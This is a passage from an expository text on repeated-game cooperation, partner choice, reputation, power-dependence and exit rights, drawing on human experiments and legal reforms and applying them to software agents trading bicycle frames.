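A marketplace that logs every delivery and payment between software agents could apply a rule like the arbitrator's. But the arbitrator in the experiment knew exactly what each partner had chosen, whereas a log might record that a batch of frames was faulty without recording whether the workshop's agent had skimped. An agent that could influence the log would also have a new way to cheat.

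Under all three rules, either partner could end up with the larger amount. Wilson and Wu did not test a rule that always favours the same partner. They note that such a rule could allow "abusive" equilibria, in which the favoured partner defects while the other keeps cooperating under the threat of a break-up.

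## Choosing partners, and caring for partners who cannot be replaced

In a marketplace of strangers, a workshop that catches a buyer's agent cheating can leave, but it can't warn the next workshop. Suppose the marketplace publishes every agent's record, and agents refuse to deal with anyone who has defected on a cooperator. An agent that defects then gains once and gets nothing afterwards, as it would if locked in with a grim-trigger player. Cooperation therefore requires only the δ that a locked-in pair needs, so a reliable public record can sustain cooperation without locking partners together, and the agents can skip the trust-building phase.

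*Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* (Takács, Gross and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on records of this kind. The simplest formal version, by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, is an "image score" that counts how often a player has helped others. If players choose partners by such scores, cooperators can choose to deal only with each other, which gives everyone else a reason to improve. Players then compete to be chosen, so even a reliable player has a reason to do more than it must. For example, a buyer deciding between two workshops that always deliver may pick the one that also delivers early.

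The record has to be accurate, though. Takács and colleagues warn that people may be able to buy a good reputation without earning it, and then exploit the cooperators it attracts. A workshop could do this by filling its record with sham orders from an accomplice. Takács and colleagues also cite studies in which reputation increased cooperation less when it belonged to a group instead of an individual. This may matter if one company runs many agents under a single name.

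Information about how others have behaved may do little to raise cooperation if people can't use it to choose partners. Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, had 156 subjects play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in groups of six. Some saw only the results of their own games, while others saw the results of every game in the group. Seeing everyone's results did not raise cooperation. Subjects could play differently against someone with a bad record, but they could not stop playing with that person.

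### Cutting ties with defectors

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, tested partner choice on networks of people. A player who cooperated benefited all of their neighbours equally, so they couldn't retaliate against one neighbour by defecting without also hurting the rest. But cutting a link affected only the neighbour at the other end.

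Cooperation decayed when the experimenters shuffled the network at random every round, kept it fixed, or let players change their links only occasionally. It stayed high when players could change their links often. These players tended to break links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators, so players who defected lost partners.

The decay of cooperation on the fixed network does not necessarily count against the idea that being stuck together leads to cooperation. A player in a locked-in pair can direct retaliation at the one person who deserves it, which is harder for a player stuck with several neighbours.

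More freedom to change partners doesn't always increase cooperation. *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (2013) describes online experiments with 1,529 people in 90 networks, in which cooperation did best when links changed at an intermediate rate. When they changed too slowly, people chose to have many links, even to defectors.

Partner choice also seems to change whom people are trying to impress. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, 2013) found that when players could change their network connections, their switching to cooperation did not depend on how their current neighbours behaved. They suggest that these players wanted to attract new partners, so cooperating could make sense even among defectors. Defection still spread between neighbours, probably because cooperators retaliated.

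Software can make some of the choices about partners. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) ran a public goods game with 1,024 people in 64 networks and added simple bots to some of the networks. When the bots intervened in people's choice of partners, using only local information, cooperation rose from 60.4% at baseline to 79.4% at the end.

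People can also walk away from bad neighbours, but this worked much less well in Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*. The experiment placed groups of 20 people on a virtual grid of 64 cells. In each round, players chose one move to use against all their neighbours and could also step into an adjacent empty cell. The payoffs were 8, 6, 2 and 0, which are the donation-game payoffs for b = 3 and c = 1, doubled and then increased by 2.

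Cooperation began at about 40% and settled at about 20%, close to the level in earlier grid experiments where players couldn't choose to move. Clusters of cooperators formed but broke up within a few rounds. Defectors went looking for cooperators, and cooperators at the edge of a cluster either moved away or began to defect. Defecting gained a player 2 per neighbour whatever the neighbour did, so the temptation to defect was greatest where players had the most neighbours.

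The differences between walking away and cutting a link probably explain the result. A player who steps away from a defector may also lose cooperating neighbours, and the defector can follow. The players had no labels, so they couldn't recognise anyone they had met before, and they couldn't see beyond their immediate surroundings. In these respects the grid was closer to anonymous rematching than to choosing a partner.

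### Treating a partner who might leave

If partners can leave, an agent should benefit from treating them generously and punishing them cautiously. In *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, Arai, Tooby and Cosmides (2022) studied 519 participants in the United States and 520 in Japan to test whether people adjust their behavior in this way.

The participants played a trust game twice, once as the truster and once as the responder. The truster starts with 100 points and can send some of them to the responder. The experimenters triple whatever the truster sends, and the responder decides how much to return. The truster can then spend up to 50 points on punishment, and each point spent takes three from the responder. The experimenters presented the partners as people, but they were computer programs. The points had only imaginary value.

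Half the participants learned in advance that either partner could leave after two rounds, while the other half expected to keep the same partner throughout. Everyone also answered questions about relational mobility, which is how easily the people around them can form new relationships.

Among participants who could switch partners, 38% chose to. The odds of leaving were about 4.5 times as high if the partner had returned 20% of the tripled points instead of 50%, and about three times as high if the partner had punished the participant. Punishment increased leaving most when it looked undeserved. When responders returned 40%, which left both players with a gain and almost equal totals, 73% wanted a new partner if they were punished, compared with 33% if they were not.

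Participants who thought that others could easily switch partners spent fewer points on punishment, by 0.14 standard deviations for each standard deviation of perceived mobility. They also tended to return more. This second relationship was stronger, at about 0.25, among Japanese participants and among Americans who expected a chance to switch, but it was absent among Americans who expected to keep their partner.

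However, these are correlations with beliefs that people brought to the experiment. The announcement about switching, which the experimenters assigned at random, had no effect on punishment and no clear overall effect on how much people returned. The difference between the countries is also the opposite of what the theory predicts. Relational mobility is higher in the United States, but Americans punished more, other things being equal, and only 13% of them returned 60% or more, compared with 30% of the Japanese. After one round, participants responded mainly to what their partner had done, and perceived mobility hardly mattered. The study therefore gives better evidence that people drop cheats and punishers than that they behave better in advance to avoid being dropped.

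People who choose partners also seem to judge them more by their intentions than by results. Martin and Cushman had one player divide $4 by rolling either of two dice. One die gave the roller everything two times in three and otherwise split the money evenly, while the other had the reverse odds. When the second player could reward or punish the roller, 14 of 31 responded to the choice of die and 14 to how it landed. When the second player could only stay with the roller or switch partners, 24 of 31 responded to the choice of die and 8 to the result. This makes sense because the choice of die is a better guide to the next round. A marketplace log that records only results could lead agents to drop unlucky partners whom people would keep.

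### A stake in the partner you have

Everything so far depends on somebody seeing what an agent does. Suppose the buyer's agent notices that the workshop has overlooked a safety inspection and may have to close. It could send an anonymous reminder, but this would take some effort and earn it no credit. Its only selfish reason to send one would be to avoid losing the workshop.

A player has a stake in a partner when it benefits from the partner's continued presence and wellbeing (Barclay, 2025, *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*). The player can then benefit from helping the partner even if the partner doesn't know about the help or return it. In Barclay's example, an animal benefits from protecting a tree because it rests in the tree's shade.

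His model starts with two players who already cooperate in a repeated donation game. Unobserved help is worth its cost when

(1 − f) · Δw · (b − c)/(1 − w) > a.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| b − c | What each player gains from a round of mutual cooperation | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| w | Chance that the partner remains available for another round, the continuation probability written δ until now | 0.8 |
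| Δw | How much the help raises that chance this round | 0.1 |
| f | Chance of finding a replacement if the partner is lost | varies |
| a | One-time cost of helping | 0.5 |

A partnership worth 2 a round that lasts five rounds on average is worth 10. The reminder raises the workshop's chance of surviving this round from 80% to 90%, so it saves a tenth of that value, or 1. But the buyer's agent gains this only if it couldn't replace the workshop with an equally good one. If it could do so with probability f, the reminder is worth only 1 − f. The reminder costs 0.5, so sending it is worthwhile only if f is below one half.

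Help that others can see follows a different rule. Barclay adds a probability d that the partner and a potential replacement treat a failure to help as a defection and stop cooperating for good. Observed help is worthwhile when

[Δw(1 − f) + d(w + (1 − w)f)] · (b − c)/(1 − w) > a.

With the same numbers, the left side gives the most that an agent should pay to help:

| Who sees, and how they respond | No replacement (f = 0) | Even chance of one (f = 0.5) | Certain replacement (f = 1) |
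|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Others see, but rarely mind (d = 0.2) | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Others see, and mind half the time (d = 0.5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Others see, and always mind (d = 1) | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |

A replaceable partner gets less help in secret but more in public, though only if observers are strict enough. Barclay shows that their strictness, d, must exceed Δw/(1 − w), which is 0.5 here. The agent helps more in public because it may soon need the observer as a partner and so must avoid looking callous.

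In this table, being observed matters far more than how easy it is to find a new partner. Even when no replacement is available, a strict partner who is watching raises the value of helping from 1 to 9. Barclay warns against confusing the two effects, because observation always increased helping in his model, while partner choice sometimes reduced it. If a marketplace introduces public records and free switching at the same time, its operators could easily credit the switching with an improvement that came from the records.

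The model assumes that the replacement is a conditional cooperator as good as the first partner. Barclay finds similar results when the replacement might be a defector. If an agent can keep several partners at once, a potential partner is worth impressing even when the current one survives, so partner choice is more beneficial.

Barclay cites a recent survey as tentative support for this idea. In it, relational mobility predicted how much people trusted others in general, but not how close they were to their friends.

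Having a stake in a partner doesn't make an agent treat it fairly. An agent that gets away with always defecting on a cooperative workshop earns 3 a round instead of 2, so an exploiter can have a larger stake in its partner than a cooperator does. With no replacement available, the reminder would be worth 1.5 to the exploiter but 1 to the cooperator. Barclay also counts emigration as a way of losing a partner. By the same arithmetic, an agent could gain by spending 0.5 to stop the workshop from finding other customers.

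### Who gets help in secret

In *Mutual cooperation gives you a stake in your partner’s welfare*, Pleasant and Barclay (2024) tested whether people secretly help a cooperative partner so that the partner can stay in the game. Pairs played five rounds of a prisoner's dilemma online. Each player gained 4 cents if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 8 cents and the cooperator lost 2.

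Some players could then pay a few cents to help their partner, who would never find out. In one condition, the payment raised the partner's chance of surviving into the next round from 10% to 90%. If the partner did not survive, the game ended for both players. In the control condition, the payment only added 7 cents to the partner's earnings.

The percentages below are for pairs that had cooperated or defected together in all five rounds.

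| Players who paid to help | Help kept the partner in the game | Help only raised the partner's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperated, experiment 1 | 82% | 53% |
| Always cooperated, experiment 2 | 95% | 68% |
| Always defected, experiment 1 | 39% | 33% |
| Always defected, experiment 2 | 53% | 40% |

People helped cooperative partners much more when helping kept the partnership going. Self-interest could explain the increase. An extra 80% chance of keeping a partner worth 4 cents a round is worth 3.2 cents for each further round, so even a 5-cent payment would pay for itself within two rounds. After mutual defection, the partnership had little value to preserve, and the differences in the lower half of the table could be due to chance.

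But a stake explains only part of the helping. More than half of the cooperative players paid to raise a partner's earnings, even though they gained nothing by it. The second experiment also included people who had spent five rounds on separate gambling tasks. Of these, 69% paid to keep a stranger in the stranger's own game, about the same share as paid to raise a cooperative partner's earnings.

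Another possible explanation is that cooperative pairs contain kinder people. To check this, Pleasant and Barclay looked only at players who had cooperated in the first round, before they knew anything about their partner. In the first experiment, 83% of those who ended up in mostly cooperative pairs paid to keep their partner in the game, compared with 53% in less cooperative pairs. When help affected only earnings, the figures were 49% and 41%. The experience of cooperating therefore seems to matter, although the interaction between cooperation and the type of help was clear only when they combined the two experiments.

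The most direct evidence that people take less care of partners they can replace comes from a third experiment, which varied whether the partner was replaceable. If the partner did not survive, some players would continue with a third person, and they knew whether this person had cooperated or defected in an earlier game. According to Barclay, people were less willing to save their partner when a cooperative replacement was available than when there was no replacement or only a bad one. They were also less likely to help an uncooperative partner when another cooperator was present.

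### Those nobody chooses

Partner choice rewards agents for their resources as well as their behaviour, because both affect how attractive they are as partners. In *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023) studied 336 people in groups of eight whose members differed in what they could offer.

Participants played a public goods game in pairs for 24 rounds. In each round, they received either 75 or 25 units, and the experimenters multiplied each participant's contribution by either 1.7 or 1.3 and split the result equally within the pair. Each group had two people with each combination of endowment and multiplier. In half of the groups, the experimenters rotated the partners. In the other half, participants ranked the four types of partner before every round, and a program matched them as far as the rankings allowed.

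A rich and productive partner who contributes everything gives the other player 63.75 units. A poor and unproductive partner can give at most 16.25 units, which the rich partner could match by contributing about a quarter of their endowment.

Participants named the rich and productive type as their first choice 65% of the time. Rich and productive participants usually preferred each other too, and they played together in 73% of rounds. Poor and unproductive participants played together in 67% of rounds, though they chose each other in only 17%. Pairings between these two types lasted 1.4 rounds on average, compared with 9.7 rounds for two rich and productive participants.

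| Share of all earnings | Rich and productive | Poor and unproductive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting endowments | 38% | 12% |
| Assigned partners | 33.6% | 20.2% |
| Chosen partners | 51.8% | 9.0% |

Inequality was higher when participants chose their partners than when partners were assigned, with a Gini index of 0.44 compared with 0.24 (0 means everyone has the same, and values near 1 mean one person has almost everything). Partner choice kept cooperation from declining, though this result differed between Stallen and colleagues' two groups of participants. They found no clear difference in total earnings. Participants also contributed about 51% of their endowment to the poor, unproductive partners nobody wanted, compared with 71% to rich, productive ones.

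Participants in this experiment chose a type of partner without seeing how any individual had behaved, so poor people had little chance to make up for their poverty by being generous. Stallen and colleagues expect that information about individuals' behavior could help disadvantaged people somewhat, but it couldn't help someone who has nothing to contribute.

Bad luck can put a valued partner in the same position. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides called this the Banker's Paradox, because the people who most need a loan are the worst credit risks. Barclay argues that partner choice makes the problem worse, because agents may cooperate in public while everything goes well, then switch to someone else when a partner needs help that requires sacrifice.

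Being irreplaceable does not always protect a struggling partner. Suppose a fire permanently halves what the workshop can deliver, so that b falls from 3 to 1.5 while c stays at 1. The partnership is now worth 0.5 a round instead of 2, and the reminder is worth at most 0.25. Sending it costs 0.5, so the buyer's agent has no selfish reason to do so, even if no other workshop exists. If a better workshop is available, the agent may even gain from the old one's failure.

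Partner choice favours cooperation that others can see, while having a partner who cannot be replaced favours caring for that partner even when nobody is watching, as long as the partner still has something to give. An observer may struggle to tell the two apart, because private help leaves no public record. Barclay suggests checking how an agent's partners are doing. If they are doing better than its visible behaviour would explain, it may be helping them in private, and if they keep failing, it may be harming them.

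## When one party can leave and the other cannot

Under the amended bicycle contract, only the buyer can leave. The workshop can still retaliate by shipping bad frames, but the buyer can then switch suppliers, and the workshop will have no work.

### Power as the other side's dependence

Sociologists can describe the workshop's position with a simple idea from Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). Emerson treated power as a property of a relationship rather than of a person, since someone who dominates one person may give way to another. In his account, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more when it badly wants something A can provide, and less when it can easily get the same thing elsewhere.

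Each side has some power over the other, and Emerson called the difference in their power a power advantage. If both are equally dependent, neither has an advantage, but each may still have a lot of power over the other. Two inseparable friends, for example, can talk each other into things that two acquaintances could not.

With the common payoffs, very patient players under the original contract could sustain any pattern that gave each of them more than 1 a week. Suppose the amended contract lets only the buyer leave, the buyer can get 2 a week from another supplier, and an abandoned workshop gets 0. A buyer that meets permanent defection will then leave, since staying would give it only 1. The workshop may therefore end up with 0, and the buyer never has to accept less than 2.

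| Who can leave | Limits of the buyer's average | Limits of the workshop's average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 to 4.33 | 1 to 4.33 |
| Only the buyer | 2 to 5 | 0 to 3.67 |

A patient workshop might now put up with a buyer that defects nearly every week. These are only the limits of what the pair can sustain, and they could still get 3 each. The workshop's lower limit depends entirely on what it gets once the buyer has gone. If it could fall back on repairs worth 1 a week, the buyer could take at most 4.33, as before.

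Emerson listed four ways an unequal relationship can become more equal. The weaker party can lose interest in what the stronger one offers, or find it elsewhere. The stronger party can come to value the relationship more, often because the weaker one gives it status. Or the stronger party can lose its alternatives, as when the people it was playing off against each other join forces.

People may also adapt to an unequal relationship by changing their values until the other party's demands hurt less. Emerson called this cost reduction. It leaves the weaker party just as exposed to the next demand.

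### One trader between two others

Emerson's main illustration has two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and so take turns. Then a third child, C, moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not B. A now depends less on B, and Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate B, even if none of the children understood why.

A bargaining version shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose A can split $100 with either B or C but can make only one deal per round, and B and C can deal with nobody else. If A and B agree on $50 each, C gets nothing, so C would do better to offer A $60. B would then do better to offer $70. The bidding stops only when A gets the whole $100.

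Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare derive the same result for one seller and two buyers by requiring the outcome to be stable, meaning that no group of traders could do better by dealing among themselves. If A gets less than $100, the outcome is unstable because A and the buyer left out could both gain by making a deal.

This works only because someone has to be left out. If A could make separate deals with both B and C in every round, a deal with C would no longer replace the deal with B, so A would lose $50 by refusing an even split with B.

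A's advantage also disappears if B and C can deal with each other. Any two of the three could then make $100, so a stable outcome would have to give every pair at least $100 between them. That would take $150, but only $100 is available, so no split is stable. Whoever is left out can always tempt one of the others away with a better offer, and all three are in an equally strong position.

Having many possible partners gives someone little power if those partners have good alternatives too. Sheldon (2015), in *Network Exchange Theory*, uses the example of a person with three friends. Two of them have no other friends, so she can exclude either one in favour of the other. She has no such power over the third, who has another friend.

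*Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, 2016) reviews about forty years of laboratory experiments on exchange networks. In the standard design, which Karen Cook, Emerson and two colleagues developed in 1983, each subject keeps one position in the network and exchanges offers with neighbours on how to split a fixed sum. A pair that fails to agree in time gets nothing. As the theory predicts, subjects in strong positions earn more.

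In a 1978 experiment, Cook and Emerson gave all subjects the same number of possible partners but varied what the deals were worth. In some networks all deals were worth the same, and in others deals with the person in the centre were worth more than deals among the rest. Differences in earnings persisted in the unequal networks, while they nearly vanished in the equal ones. A party can therefore be dependent on its partner even when both have the same number of alternatives, if its own alternatives are worth less.

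Weak subjects can also combine. In 1984, Cook and Gillmore let two weak subjects form a coalition against a stronger one. Coalitions were more likely when the imbalance was greater, and the coalition and the strong subject then split the profits almost equally.

The exact split is harder to predict than which party will do better. When Willer and Emanuelson compared ten theories in 2008, the one derived most directly from Emerson's work ranked ninth.

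The form of the exchange matters too. In most of these experiments, subjects negotiated binding agreements. Molm, Peterson and Takahashi (1999), in *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange*, compared such agreements with reciprocal exchange, in which people give without knowing whether or when they will get anything back. As they predicted, powerful subjects on average used their advantage less in reciprocal exchange, though the results only partly supported the more specific predictions.

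Neuhofer and colleagues describe later experiments in which subjects who had negotiated were more likely to see their partner as untrustworthy and competitive than subjects who had reached the same outcome through reciprocal exchange. The experimenters attributed a related difference, in how fair people thought an exchange was, to the open conflict in bargaining. The bicycle agents' weekly moves are closer to reciprocal exchange, since each agent has to act without a binding promise from the other. If they negotiated the price of every batch, the buyer's advantage might have a larger effect.

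Mutual dependence can bring partners closer together. Lawler and Yoon, in *Commitment in exchange relations*, found that subjects became more committed when their power was more equal and their total dependence on each other was greater. They tended to stay despite attractive alternatives, gave each other small gifts and contributed to a joint venture. Gulati and Sytch (2007) studied the procurement relationships of two major American car makers and found that they worked better for the manufacturer when it and its supplier depended heavily on each other.

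In another experiment by Lawler and colleagues, however, pairs who preferred to deal with each other felt more positive and more committed than pairs who would have preferred someone else but had no alternative.

### Extortion when one player can replace the others

The network experiments were about dividing money, whereas *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* tested one-sided power in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 167 biology students in Germany. One member of each group, the "double player", played 60 rounds against two "single players" at once and could treat them differently. The single players never played each other. The payoffs were the common ones in units of ten cents, so mutual cooperation paid each side 30 cents.

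In 17 groups, everyone kept the same partners. The other 29 had a third single player, who at first played no games and earned nothing. After every ten rounds, the double player could replace one of the active single players with the one who was waiting. Single players could not leave the double player.

The experimenters classified a double player as an extortioner if that player cooperated at least 10% less than the single players and the least cooperative single player earned less than the most cooperative one. The second condition meant that cooperating was still profitable for the single players.

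| Average cents per game in each round | Double player | Single players |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could replace partners | 20.7 | 18.8 |
| Double player could replace partners | 24.3 | 19.4 |
| Of these, 13 groups with an extortioner | 27.1 | 16.1 |
| Of these, 16 groups without one | 22.1 | 22.1 |

The power to replace partners increased cooperation, but the double players got most of the benefit. Earnings per game also leave out the rounds a player sat out. Because three people shared two places, the average single player sat out a third of the rounds. Counting those rounds, the average single player's earnings work out at about €7.80 for the whole game, compared with €11.30 where nobody could replace anyone.

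Of the 29 double players who could replace their partners, 13 qualified as extortioners, compared with only one of the 17 who could not. In both groups, about three quarters met the condition that cooperating should be beneficial. The difference arose because far more of those who could replace their partners met the other condition, which was cooperating less than their partners did.

Extortioners returned a partner's cooperation 43% of the time, while the single players facing them did so 78% of the time. Double players enforced this imbalance by choosing whom to bench. Across all groups with replacement, a single player who had cooperated less than the other active single player had a 61% chance of losing their place, compared with 21% otherwise. The few who resisted an extortioner usually lost their places soon after, and the questionnaires suggest that many came to regret resisting.

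An extortioner and a single player together earned 43.2 cents a game, about the same as the 44.2 cents in the other groups with replacement, so extortion mainly moved money from one side to the other. But the double players chose whether to extort, so the comparison may partly reflect other differences between the groups.

In theory, the double players could have taken much more. The bench lowers the payoff a single player can guarantee from 10 cents to nothing, just as abandonment does for the workshop. In some equilibria, the single players always cooperate and the double player defects in almost every round, which would earn the double player nearly 50 cents a game. The highest average for any double player was 34.3 cents, and slightly more than half did not extort at all.

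Double players had this power because they could leave one partner and had another waiting. They lost nothing by benching someone, and the benched player had a strong reason to cooperate once back in the game. A buyer whose only alternative to the workshop was a worse supplier would have a weaker threat.

Andrighetto and Grieco (2020), in *Peer effects on compliance with extortive requests*, studied a stronger party who could punish the others but not replace them. In fixed groups of three, one person could demand any part of what the other two had earned in a quiz. The other two could refuse, but the first person could then pay to remove some of their questions in the next round. The sums transferred were rather small, and punishment was rare but effective. When victims could see how much of a demand the other victim had met, they tended to do the same. The two experiments differ in too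 many ways to attribute the small sums to the stronger party's inability to replace the others, but this one shows that one-sided power need not lead to large demands.

### When complaining works

The weaker party might also complain. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's ideas into a game between a government and a citizen. The same game can describe a buyer that has just taken something worth 1 from the workshop by cutting the price it pays.

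1. The workshop leaves, complains or puts up with the cut. If it leaves, it gets E, and the buyer keeps the 1. If it puts up with the cut, it gets 0, and the buyer gets 1 + L, where L is the value of keeping the workshop.
2. If the workshop complains, it pays a cost c. The buyer then restores the price or ignores the complaint. Restoring the price gives the workshop 1 − c and the buyer L.
3. If the buyer ignores the complaint, the workshop either leaves, which gives it E − c and the buyer 1, or stays, which gives it −c and the buyer 1 + L.

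Clark and colleagues solve the game by working backwards from the last step. There, the workshop will leave only if E is greater than 0, so its threat to leave is credible only in that case. If the workshop would stay, the buyer does best to ignore its complaint. If the workshop would leave, the buyer gets 1 by ignoring the complaint and L by giving way, so the buyer gives way only if L is greater than 1. The workshop complains if it expects to succeed and 1 − c is at least as much as E.

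With a complaint costing 0.2, the workshop would respond to the price cut as follows:

| What the workshop gets by leaving (E) | Buyer needs the workshop (L = 1.5) | Buyer can do without it (L = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Puts up with the cut | Puts up with the cut |
| 0.3 | Complains, and the buyer restores the price | Leaves |
| 0.9 | Leaves without complaining | Leaves |

Complaining works only if the workshop can leave and the buyer needs the workshop. Clark and colleagues stress that both conditions are necessary, contrary to the common view that being able to leave is enough to give someone bargaining power. If the buyer doesn't need the workshop, being able to leave lets the workshop escape but can't make the buyer behave better. In Emerson's terms, a good exit makes the workshop less dependent on the buyer, but the workshop's power over the buyer comes from the buyer's dependence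 on the workshop.

In an extended version, the government first decides whether to take anything. If it needs a citizen who can leave, it takes nothing. In the example with L = 1.5, the buyer gets 1.5 if it leaves the price alone. If it cuts the price, it must either restore it after a troublesome complaint or lose the workshop and get only 1. The most powerful citizens therefore never need to complain. Clark and colleagues mention the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family that reportedly controlled 40% of the country's stock market in the late 1990s and whose motto means "To be, not to be seen".

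Silence is therefore hard to interpret. A citizen may be silent because the government already does what she wants, or because complaining would be useless. Her silence also doesn't show whether the government needs her, since a government can ignore a citizen who can't leave whether or not it needs her.

Clark and colleagues give the example of East Germany, whose government seemed stable and fairly independent of its people. In May 1989, Hungary opened its border with Austria, giving East Germans their first credible way out since 1961. People who had seemed loyal began to protest in large numbers, and the government eventually opened the Berlin Wall. Clark and colleagues think this revealed that the government had needed its citizens' support.

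Clark and colleagues define exit broadly, to include any change in behaviour that denies the government a citizen's loyalty, such as working less. By that definition, a workshop that could gain by shipping worse frames would have an exit even while serving out its contract. The claim that complaints are useless without an exit therefore applies only to a party that has no response that would leave it better off than putting up with the loss.

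Schoppa argues that the model also leaves out how people come to organise, and how complaints can inform a ruler who doesn't know how far they can push people. Nobody can escape a sharp rise in the price of water by doing without it, so people have more reason to act together. He expects governments to respond best when leaving is either very easy or impossible. In between, people may neither leave nor organise. Schoppa calls for experiments to test this hypothesis. A single workshop has nobody to organise with, but its complaint could still warn the buyer that another price cut would put the workshop out of business.

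### Whether an exit ends domination

Emerson defined power as a potential that the parties may test only occasionally. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Pettit, object to this potential even when no one uses it. Lovett's account ties domination to how hard it is to leave.

If a party becomes dependent when leaving is hard, making it easier to leave should reduce domination. The political theorist Robert Taylor defends this view in *Exit Left* (2017). According to Schoppa, Taylor proposes letting people choose among competing local governments and giving poorer residents money and information so that they can choose too.

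But an exit only limits how badly the stronger party can treat the weaker one. If the workshop could get 2 a week by leaving, the buyer could still decide whether to give it an average of 2 or 3. The buyer would lose that choice only if the workshop could switch to an equally good alternative without loss. Even then, the workshop might leave one buyer for another with the same powers, like a worker who can quit any one job but must always have one.

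Leaving may also have little effect on an organisation that doesn't depend on the person who leaves. Schoppa points out that no healthcare provider depends much on one subscriber, especially if another replaces them. Many people also have few hospitals or schools within reach.

Rules can limit power without anyone leaving. In Emerson's example, a university dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty support the demand. If the dean tried to make the professor polish the dean's car, the same colleagues would side with the professor. The professor doesn't need to change jobs to be protected, but the protection lasts only as long as the colleagues are willing to enforce the limit.

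### When the law made leaving easier

Changes to American divorce law provide evidence from outside the laboratory because states made them at different times, many in the 1970s. Before these reforms, someone who wanted a divorce generally needed the other spouse's consent or proof of wrongdoing. Unilateral divorce let either spouse end the marriage alone. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2006) compared trends in states that adopted unilateral divorce with trends in states that did not.

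After the reforms, suicide among women fell by 8% to 16%. Domestic violence fell by roughly 30% for both men and women, and the number of women murdered by their partners fell by about 10%. Stevenson and Wolfers suggest that some victims left violent marriages, while some abusers behaved better because their spouses could now leave. The evidence is weaker for murder than for suicide, and the estimates for violence rely on household surveys from only two dates, about a decade apart.

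Goodman-Bacon (2021) re-examined the suicide result in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*. The usual statistical method partly compares states that are changing their law with states that have already changed it. Suicide was still falling in those earlier states, so the comparison made the average effect look smaller than it was.

The reforms gave both spouses the right to leave, so a violent husband could now threaten to leave too. The results suggest that the right was worth more to the spouse who suffered more in the marriage.

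A reform in the United Arab Emirates is closer to the amended bicycle contract. Migrant workers there had needed their employer's permission to change firms, even after their contract ended. Without it, they generally had to leave the country before taking another job there. From 2011, the government let workers change employers without permission at the end of a contract. *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (Naidu, Nyarko and Wang, 2016) compares workers whose contracts expired before the reform with those whose contracts expired after it.

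The reform raised the earnings of workers already in the country by about 10%. More of them changed employers, but more also stayed with their firm, because fewer left the country. Being able to leave seems to have improved the terms for many who stayed, as the bargaining models predict. However, firms became less keen to recruit new migrants and paid them less, because a worker who can leave later is worth less to an employer at the start.

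### What carries over to artificial agents

The effects of dependence apply to any agent that responds to payoffs. A buyer's agent could learn to play two suppliers off against each other without knowing anything about power or seeing the whole network. But it has this advantage only if it must leave one of them out. Software can often handle many deals at once, so the advantage may come from a limit the agent's owner sets, such as a budget for a single batch of frames.

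Some of Emerson's remedies may not work for software. A workshop's agent that has to maximise sales can't decide to care less about them, and it can't win over a buyer's agent with praise if that agent values only money. It could still look for other customers. Several workshops' agents could also form a coalition, which might be easy if they are copies of the same program, but their owners could face accusations of price-fixing.

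The experiments with people are a poor guide to how much of its power an artificial agent will use. Sixteen of the 29 double players who could replace their partners did not extort them, and people in the trading experiments cared about how they had reached an agreement. An artificial agent may have more restraint than this or none, depending on how its developers trained it.

The two legal reforms gave the right to leave to the people who suffered from staying. A workshop's agent may have a command for ending the contract but no stake in using it, because the workshop's owner bears the loss from bad terms. The agent's ability to leave is therefore separate from the firm's. A firm might replace its agent every week and remain trapped in the contract, or end the contract and use the same agent elsewhere. The rise in wages has a counterpart in a contract between programs, since firms can measure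 the terms their agents obtain, but the falls in suicide and violence have no obvious counterpart.

An operator could test whether the workshop's agent is trapped by temporarily offering it another customer, much as the opening of the Hungarian border gave East Germans a way to leave. This would be more reliable than treating the absence of complaints as evidence that the agent isn't trapped. If the buyer then improves its terms, it needed the workshop and had been taking advantage of the workshop's lack of alternatives. If the buyer lets the workshop go, it could do without the workshop, and complaining would never have helped.

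## Reinforcement learners that can leave their partners

A workshop's agent can start without a strategy and learn one from its payoffs through reinforcement learning, so nobody has to program it with Out-for-Tat or a trust-building phase. Several groups have trained populations of selfish learners to see whether they find such rules by themselves.

Most of these experiments use Q-learning. For each situation and each possible move, the agent stores an estimate, the Q-value, of the total payoff it will get from then on. After each move it shifts the estimate slightly towards what it actually got. It usually picks the move with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another. The standard update is

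Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where s is the situation, a the move, r the payoff just received and s′ the next situation. The learning rate α sets the size of the shift, and γ is the weight on later payoffs.

### Why these learners defect without partner choice

Suppose Q-learners play the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs and meet a random partner in every round. Defecting earns an agent 2 more than cooperating if its partner cooperates and 1 more if its partner defects, and the partner is gone before it can respond. The agents therefore come to estimate a higher value for defecting, and the whole population learns to defect.

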